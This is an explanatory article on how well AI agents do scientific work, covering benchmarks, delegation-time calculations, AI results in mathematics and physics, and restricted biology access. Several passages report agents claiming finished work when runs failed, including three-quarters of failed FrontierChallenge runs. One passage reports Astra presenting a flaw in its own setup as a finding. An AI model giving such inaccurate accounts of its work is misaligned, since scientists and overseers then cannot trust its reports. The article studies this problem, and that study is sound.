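The agent must deliver a script, five kinds of table, an annotated image, plots and a report. To pass, it needs at least 99.9 points out of 100. Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6 did best, passing 20 of the 97 tasks each, or 20.6%. The average number of points was much higher, up to 87.9 for Sol. The difference between the two measures varied a lot by field:

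| Field | Tasks | Best average score | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 60% |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 38% |
| Materials characterisation | 22 | 88.1 | 9% |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 4% |
| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 20% |
| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0% |

The grading may partly explain the near-zero pass rates. A language model, Sol, judges some of the criteria three times, and the grader averages the results. If a perfect submission lost a five-point criterion in one of the three rounds, it would score 98.3 and fail. In materials characterisation and analytical chemistry, at least 95% of failed submissions had lost points on criteria Sol judged, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry. Sol also judged its own submissions as well as those of competing models.

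Su and colleagues then looked at the last message in 970 runs that used Claude Code. Of the 849 runs that failed, 641 (75.5%) ended with wording that indicated completion, and only 13 with wording that indicated work was still in progress. Among the 121 that passed, 90.1% ended with wording that indicated completion. Such wording was therefore very little help in judging whether a run had passed, since about 14.5% of the runs that claimed completion had passed, compared with 12.5% of all runs.

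Not all of the 641 messages were serious misreports. An agent with 98 points might reasonably believe it had finished, and Su and colleagues searched for certain words without judging whether each message as a whole was honest. Runs that scored below 50 out of 100 are more worrying, because 61.2% of them also ended with the agent claiming it had finished.

Tool errors were also a poor warning of failure. Agents hit at least one in 94.2% of successful runs and 80.7% of failed ones, probably because long calculations usually involve running into errors and fixing them.

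FrontierChallenge can't confirm or contradict the September jump, because Su and colleagues didn't test Astra, Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. Its ranking of the older models only partly matches that of Terminal-Bench-Science. Sol's scores are similar on both, at 20.6% and 22.4%. Opus 5 scored 17.5% on FrontierChallenge, below Sol, but 30.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Grok 4.6 tied for first place on FrontierChallenge, while even its successor, Grok 4.7, reached only 14.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Running the newer models on Apodex's private tasks would be a good check on the jump, since nobody selected those tasks specifically to defeat Sol and Opus 5.

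### Research with fewer instructions

The tests so far all give the agent its question. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from the biology company Gamow Labs, instead tested whether agents could choose the next experiment. It used 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and gave the agent everything known at the time. A grader then compared the agent's proposal with the laboratory's decision, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria.

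On LabBench, Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Opus 5.5 40.5%, Grok 4.7 29.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 18.4%. The four models rank in the same order on Terminal-Bench-Science, but the differences are much larger. Astra's score there is more than five times Gemini's, compared with about twice on LabBench. Reilly and colleagues found that agents interpreted earlier experiments well and often had the knowledge they needed, since a one-sentence hint could bring it out. But the agents lacked the judgement to use that knowledge without being prompted. The laboratory's own choice may not always have been the best, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad proposal.

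LabBench has no scores for earlier models, so it can't show a rise. The same is true of the follow-up papers that Welleck collected from nine agents, none of which met all of the scientists' conditions.

Most other tests of open-ended research are about machine learning, so they are only indirect evidence about natural science. Machine learning experiments run entirely on a computer, often give results within hours, and concern a subject that AI developers know well. An agent that does well on these tests might still be unable to study melting glaciers. A low score could reflect a lack of general research skills, such as knowing when to abandon an idea, or just a lack of machine learning knowledge.

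FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, has 25 such challenges. One is to train a language model without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, an agent has 12 hours, powerful processors and access to papers and datasets. The organisers don't tell it exactly how they will judge its final result, so it has to decide how to measure its progress and how far to trust those measurements. Terminal-Bench-Science also hides its tests but specifies the result the agent must deliver.

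Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523 on a scale that Synthetic Sciences adjusted to make the challenges comparable. Opus 5.5 came second and Astra third. None of the five models reached the high-performance level on any challenge. Astra's third place suggests that its lead in scientific terminal tasks doesn't carry over to this kind of research, although a comparison of three models on one test is weak evidence.

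*Automating ML for Science* (2026) is closer to natural science because its 25 tasks apply machine learning to scientific problems. Four older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each had 12 hours to improve on a working method. They mostly used standard engineering techniques and rarely developed ideas specific to the scientific problem. Newer models may do better.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest trial, which gave agents six days. It examined two research projects in detail, and each produced a complete paper. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that the agents had budgets of $3,000 and could review literature, write code and run experiments. But they repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses, and expert reviewers rejected both papers, with some verdicts of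 "strong reject". The study appeared in July, so it doesn't cover the models behind the September jump.

The agents could ask several AI reviewing tools for comments on their drafts, but they made poor use of these tools. One tool was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. When the tools criticised the work, the agents didn't reconsider their data or methods.

At the end, the agents also reviewed the papers without being told who wrote them, and listed many of the same weaknesses that the human experts had found. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case developers could use AI reviews as a training signal. They point out that two rejected papers can't establish this, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

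## What higher scores would mean for research outside mathematics

A score on Terminal-Bench-Science measures how often an agent completes well-defined computational tasks. Higher scores will lead to more discoveries only if agents also do well on scientists' own problems, someone can tell their correct results from their wrong ones, and computation was what was holding the research up. Mathematics came close to meeting these conditions in 2026, so it is the natural precedent.

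### The precedent in mathematics

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 13% to 97.6% in eleven months, and AI began to settle famous open problems at about the same time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

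In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude had failed at the same problem earlier, although Anthropic reports that the attempt accidentally produced a related new result.

OpenAI says Astra had already helped solve long-open problems before it got its near-perfect score, so high scores didn't simply come before discoveries. Astra also resolved only two of the 68 unsolved Erdős conjectures that Epoch AI's benchmark tested it on, so its near-perfect score doesn't mean it can solve most open problems. Scores and discoveries probably rose together because the same improvements in the models caused both.

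There are good reasons to expect other sciences to follow mathematics. The same models work in both, and reinforcement learning can improve a model on any task that a program can grade. The record science score of 68% also falls between the FrontierMath scores of GPT-5.2 Pro (31%) and Claude Fable 5 (88%), both of which came out before the Navier–Stokes proof. By that comparison, the other sciences would be months behind mathematics rather than decades.

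This is a weak way to forecast, since a percentage depends on how hard the designers made the test. Progress is also uneven across subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's overall index by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167.

### Checking a proof and checking a measurement

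The main objection to the precedent is that a computer can easily check a proof, while a claim about the natural world often needs new data. AI has widened this difference because, in mathematics, it speeds up both finding results and checking them. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians had accepted a proof since the 1990s, so the achievement was to put it in a form that a computer could verify.

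In *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, Linford (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed shapes for proteins meant to attach to particular target molecules. A laboratory made and tested 322 of the proteins, and 35 attached to their targets. More computation might have improved the designs, but finding out which ones worked took a physical experiment. Even a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a drug.

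An 11% success rate is useful here because one laboratory can test hundreds of proteins. It would be much less useful if each test were a clinical trial. The objection is therefore about the cost of checking, which varies widely between sciences.

Imperfect checks matter most when few results are correct. If agents produced 1,000 results and 3% were correct, about Astra's rate on the Erdős conjectures, Lean would accept the 30 correct proofs and reject the other 970. An experimental check might accept every correct result but also 5% of the wrong ones, the false-positive rate at the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would then accept 30 correct results and about 49 wrong ones, so most of the accepted results would be false. If 68% of the results were correct, the same check would accept 680 correct results and 16 wrong ones. Researchers in empirical sciences therefore need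 agents to have a much higher success rate than mathematicians do before they can trust results produced in bulk.

Some empirical claims can be tested without a new experiment. An astronomer can test a pattern from one survey of galaxies against another public survey, and a biologist can set aside some patients' data before the analysis to test the result on. But existing data are limited, and an agent that tries thousands of hypotheses on the same archive will find some that fit by chance. Some results in mathematics are also hard to check, such as long arguments that nobody has written in Lean.

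### When delegating a task saves time

A scientist who gives an analysis to an agent has to check the result and, if it is wrong, do the job after all. If the job takes the scientist T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking takes c hours, the average time is:

c + (1 − p)T

This is less than T when c is below pT. For a 20-hour job, Opus 5's 30% allows up to 6 hours of checking and Astra's 68% allows up to 13.6. The average saving is pT − c:

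| Hours of checking | Hours saved at 30% | Hours saved at 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| 10 | −4.0 | 3.6 |

The time saved can grow faster than the score. If checking takes four hours, a little more than doubling the success rate saves almost five times as much time.

The time a scientist spends explaining the job also counts toward c. The benchmark doesn't measure this time, because its contributors have already written precise instructions and reviewers have spent hours improving them. A scientist who needs two hours to describe the data and the goal has used a third of the allowance at 30% before checking anything.

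The calculation also assumes that the check catches every failure. Suppose it misses one in five, and each missed failure wastes 200 hours, perhaps because a laboratory runs an experiment based on a false result. At 30%, delegating then takes more time than it saves, even if the check takes no time. At 68%, the limit on checking time falls from 13.6 hours to about 2.

A fair comparison also has to count scientists' mistakes. If one in 20 of the scientist's own analyses contained an error that wasted as much time, the limit at 68% would rise again to about 9.5 hours. At 30%, delegating would still lose time.

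The agent's own account of its work doesn't help much with checking, since three-quarters of the failed runs in FrontierChallenge ended with a message suggesting that the job was complete. Experience with the agent helps more, because a scientist can learn which jobs to delegate. Anthropic found that models pass most of the science tasks either nearly always or almost never. Astra's 68% could come from a 95% success rate on seven-tenths of a scientist's jobs and 5% on the rest. If checking takes eight hours, delegating every job would take an average of 14.4 hours per job, and delegating only the suitable ones would reduce the average to 12.3 hours.

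### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

A benchmark can't measure p for a scientist's own projects. Epoch AI has come closer to measuring this by giving models work from its employees' jobs. Its research is about AI, so it resembles economics or data analysis more than laboratory science, but it includes designing experiments and deciding what the results mean.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that a person who submitted work of this quality would have to revise it, and that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

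AI agents can mistake a flaw in their own method for a result, which would worry experimental scientists. When Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The Raman agent in the first Terminal-Bench made the same kind of mistake, but a test with known values caught it. New research wouldn't have known values to test against, so a colleague would have to notice that the limit was too low.

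In the November round, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but again no model met the standard on any task. Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans, which makes it risky to let a model do the checking.

Delegation can save time even when the work is imperfect, because a good draft may be quicker to repair than to replace. If a 20-hour job needs 4 hours of checking and 6 hours of repairs, the scientist saves half the time. Counting only perfect work misses this saving, because p was then zero on every task and delegation could never save time. Pass/fail scores on Terminal-Bench-Science also hide such savings. Repair time depends on the fault, though. Renaming a column takes a minute, while a badly chosen output limit means running the experiment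 again. Hong and colleagues also caution that the models may have met mostly the easier criteria.

Epoch AI dropped a task from the trial that involved making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, and the organisation now partly automates that step. The statement that no model met the standard therefore covers only the work left after Epoch AI had removed what AI could already do.

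### Results in theoretical physics

Models that don't meet the standard expected of an employee can still make discoveries. In 2026, many of their discoveries outside mathematics were in theoretical physics. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) describes two that Fable 5.2 made.

The first concerns the Hawking–Page transition. In 1983, Stephen Hawking and Don Page showed that in a certain simplified universe, hot gas turns into a black hole abruptly as the temperature rises, much as water boils. Their calculation works only while space has a definite shape, so for smaller universes physicists rely on holographic duality, which treats a universe with gravity as equivalent to a quantum system without gravity in one fewer dimension. Reed (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems* that physicists set out the quantum calculation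 in 2003, but nobody completed it until several copies of Fable 5.2, working together, found that the transition is abrupt in this case too.

Much of the work in such a problem is finding the sign of one number. Near a transition, physicists can often write the energy of a system as am² + bm⁴, where m measures how far the system has changed and a falls as the temperature rises. If b is positive, m grows smoothly from zero once a becomes negative. If b is negative, a state with a large m becomes favourable while a is still positive, and the system jumps to that state. The preprint reports b, the quartic coefficient. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) notes that the preprint credits only an internal Claude research model, without giving a version, so readers can't tell from the preprint alone whether a scientist with the public model could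 repeat the work.

The second result is about the modular bootstrap, a method that uses mathematical consistency to work out limits on the energies a quantum theory can have. Through the same duality, those limits also apply to black holes.

Another physics result is more directly relevant to long computations. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation that researchers understood in principle but considered too laborious. The goal was to calculate a scattering amplitude, which gives the probability that colliding particles will scatter in a particular way. Physicists calculate it as a series of corrections, each with one more "loop" and far more terms than the last. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) reports that Claude reached the ninth loop about a month later, in a simplified theory called N=4 super-Yang–Mills.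 Von Hippel chose a computation rather than a problem that needed a new idea because it is hard to predict how difficult a new idea will be to find. Like a Terminal-Bench-Science task, the challenge has a clear goal, and the difficulty lies in carrying it out.

Two theoretical physicists have also used Claude as a collaborator to solve a problem they had been stuck on for ten years, according to Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*.

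None of these results needed a new measurement. Physicists could compare them with known cases or repeat the calculation, much as mathematicians check a proof. So the precedent extends beyond pure mathematics, but mainly to work that is similarly easy to check.

Correct results can also be uninteresting. The physicist Matthew Schwartz built BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, with Claude's help. Similar calculations turn up in many sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) found in *Claude-shaped science* that these connections were often technically correct but scientifically uninteresting until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. A benchmark can't reveal this problem because its contributors have already chosen questions that matter to them.

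### Experiments that agents run themselves

Some developers are trying to remove the limit on data by connecting agents to laboratories. In a closed-loop system, an agent proposes an experiment, runs it, and uses the result to choose the next one. In August 2026, Google researchers published such a system, which extends their earlier Co-Scientist. Torres (2026), in *No. 023*, a newsletter on AI in science, says the new system completed full research cycles in three fields and operated physical laboratory equipment.

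However, the discovery that Torres singles out is about AI itself. The system devised a way to use extra computation when answering medical questions, and this method beat six frontier models on HealthBench. Such research is much easier to automate than experiments on living cells, because a computer can run and score each attempt.

In a similar result from June, Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5, with only high-level guidance from people, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller. A program can also score this kind of result.

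Torres compared Google's system with the 30% record on Terminal-Bench-Science, from the same week, and concluded that autonomous methods could handle narrow, well-defined problems but that general scientific competence remained far off. A model released three days later more than doubled the record. But we would expect higher scores on well-defined tasks if autonomous methods can handle such problems, so the increase doesn't refute Torres's conclusion about general competence.

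Better robots would widen the range of experiments agents can run. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's view that faster laboratory research depends on AI's ability to act in the physical world. In simulation, Fable 5.2 controlled a two-armed robot better than other frontier models and most systems built specifically for robots. It has also used real robots to unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube. Handling living tissue is harder, since a dropped patient sample may be impossible to replace.

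### How much faster a whole project becomes

Even a perfect agent can speed up only the part of a project that it does. If that part takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Speeding up one part of a project can save no more than the time that part takes, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If computation takes 40 weeks of a 100-week project, making it ten times faster cuts those 40 weeks to 4. The project then takes 64 weeks, which is about 1.6 times faster. Even if the computation took no time, the project would be only about 1.7 times faster.

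A tenfold improvement is also optimistic once checking time is included. In the earlier example with a 68% success rate and four hours of checking, a 20-hour job took an average of 10.4 hours, or about 1.9 times faster. If all the computation in the project sped up by that much, the project would be 1.24 times faster. At a 30% success rate, it would be only 1.04 times faster, which the scientist might not notice.

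The formula assumes that a project always needs the same mix of steps. In practice, scientists do more of whatever has become cheap, for instance by screening a thousand molecules on a computer and making only the ten best. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when the steps have to stay in fixed proportions and rises as one step becomes better at replacing another. In a standard economic model, the factor for the same project depends heavily on it:

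| Elasticity (σ) | Computation ten times faster | Computation takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 | No limit |

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that when σ is below 1, growth is held back by the essential tasks that are hardest to improve, however good machines become at the rest. Likewise, as agents get better at computation, the length of a research project depends more on its other tasks.

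### Which fields would gain most

How much a field gains therefore depends on what holds it up. The shares in this table are invented, but the differences between the fields are realistic:

| Type of project | Share of time spent on computational work | Ten times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysing a telescope archive | 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Climate modelling | 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
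| Laboratory biology | 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| Clinical trial | 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Astronomy is well placed to benefit from better agents because telescopes produce large public archives, and much of the work is separating a faint signal from noise and foreground light. An agent that could reliably do the Terminal-Bench-Science task on the cosmic microwave background would be immediately useful to cosmologists. But when noise in the maps limits how precise the answer can be, improving it requires a new telescope.

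Climate scientists also do much of their work on computers, but part of that time goes to running simulations. An agent can write the code for a simulation in an afternoon, but the simulation might still take three weeks to run on a supercomputer. The agent could find a faster approximation, which somebody would then have to validate. Scientists will also have to wait decades to check a forecast for 2050 directly, so for now they test their models on the past climate.

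In laboratory biology, cells and mice grow at their own pace, and samples can fail for reasons that no program can fix. The melanoma study described earlier discarded more than half of its tissue samples before the analysis began. BixBench3 and similar tests suggest that agents have improved less at biological analysis than their scores on Terminal-Bench-Science imply, so biologists may see a smaller gain even in the computational part of their work.

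Clinical trials seem the least promising, because measuring five-year survival takes five years. But the indirect effects could be much larger than the table suggests. If one candidate drug in ten succeeds, a company needs an average of ten trials per success. Better analysis that raised the rate to one in five would halve that number without shortening any trial.

Better drugs also need smaller trials, because the number of patients required falls with the square of the effect size. A trial needs about 400 patients in each group to reliably detect an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations, but only about 100 to detect an improvement of 0.4. So AI may best speed up medicine by choosing better treatments to test.

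### Forecasts of faster science

Terminal-Bench predicts only that agents will free some of scientists' time, and the delegation calculation supports this for jobs that are much quicker to check than to do. Whether that time leads to more discoveries depends on how scientists use it. An astronomer could try more ideas on the same data, while a biologist might spend it waiting for cells to grow.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He imagined AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots that carry them out. AI that only analysed data couldn't produce this tenfold gain. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work, and computation is nowhere near 90% of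 biology.

He accepted that cells, missing data and human institutions would slow this down, but argued that much of biology's progress comes from a few powerful methods, which more insight could have produced earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before they realised they could use it to edit genes. A discovery like that makes many slow experiments unnecessary, so the limit set by Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed list of steps, doesn't apply.

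Scores on Terminal-Bench-Science provide little evidence for or against this argument, because each task supplies the question and the data. The more relevant evidence is discouraging so far. On LabBench, where agents had to choose the next experiment, the best met about 41% of the criteria, and the models Epoch AI tested tended to reuse existing ideas. Amodei also has a financial interest in the argument because his company sells the models, though that doesn't make it wrong.

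Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slow change even if models keep improving. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between what a model can do, the products people build with it, and the time organisations take to adapt to those products. Electric motors brought only modest gains to factories at first because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working, which took decades. To benefit from faster analysis, a laboratory would similarly need more samples, more technicians and quicker approval for its experiments.

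The two have also warned that AI could make science worse. In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), they note that the number of published papers has grown enormously without matching progress, and argue that AI could add even more papers. In the delegation calculation, a scientist who skips the checks saves time but leaves the checking to referees and readers.

Adoption has been fast in some respects. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. They use language models for tasks such as literature review, writing and coding. A biologist can adopt these uses without changing how the laboratory works, so their spread doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. Reorganising a laboratory around agents that choose the experiments would be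 a better test of their view.

Better models could also make some of this disagreement outdated. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with gaps that are harder to describe than simple errors. His definition deliberately excludes the physical world and dealing with other people. If the remaining gaps close, computational work could become cheap in every science, and the forecasts would differ mainly on how much experiments and institutions slow the rest of the work.

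### Restricted access in biology

The skills that help a biologist develop a vaccine can also help someone make a weapon, so developers restrict their strongest models most heavily in the life sciences. Anthropic judges that Fable 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, meaning the model could help a person with basic technical training produce biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's more serious category, CB-2, is for models that could replace human experts in creating new or heavily modified threats.

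Buntz reports that Fable 5.1 passes questions about professional research in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design to the older Opus 5. The less restricted Mythos 5.1 is available only to selected US organisations, some of which get access through a verification programme that Anthropic developed with the US government. Anthropic hasn't published the criteria for joining. According to Linford, Anthropic split access this way again in November, releasing Fable 5.2 to all paying customers and its Mythos counterpart only to vetted groups.

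For a scientist without special access, the score of the model that answers matters more than the best score. On the leaderboard's life sciences tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 38.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.8%. For a 20-hour job, the limit on checking would be about 7.7 hours with Fable 5.1 and 6 hours with Opus 5. This difference is small, but it will grow if public models improve while an older model keeps handling the restricted subjects. A virologist outside the approved organisations could then see life sciences scores rise for years without getting a better assistant.
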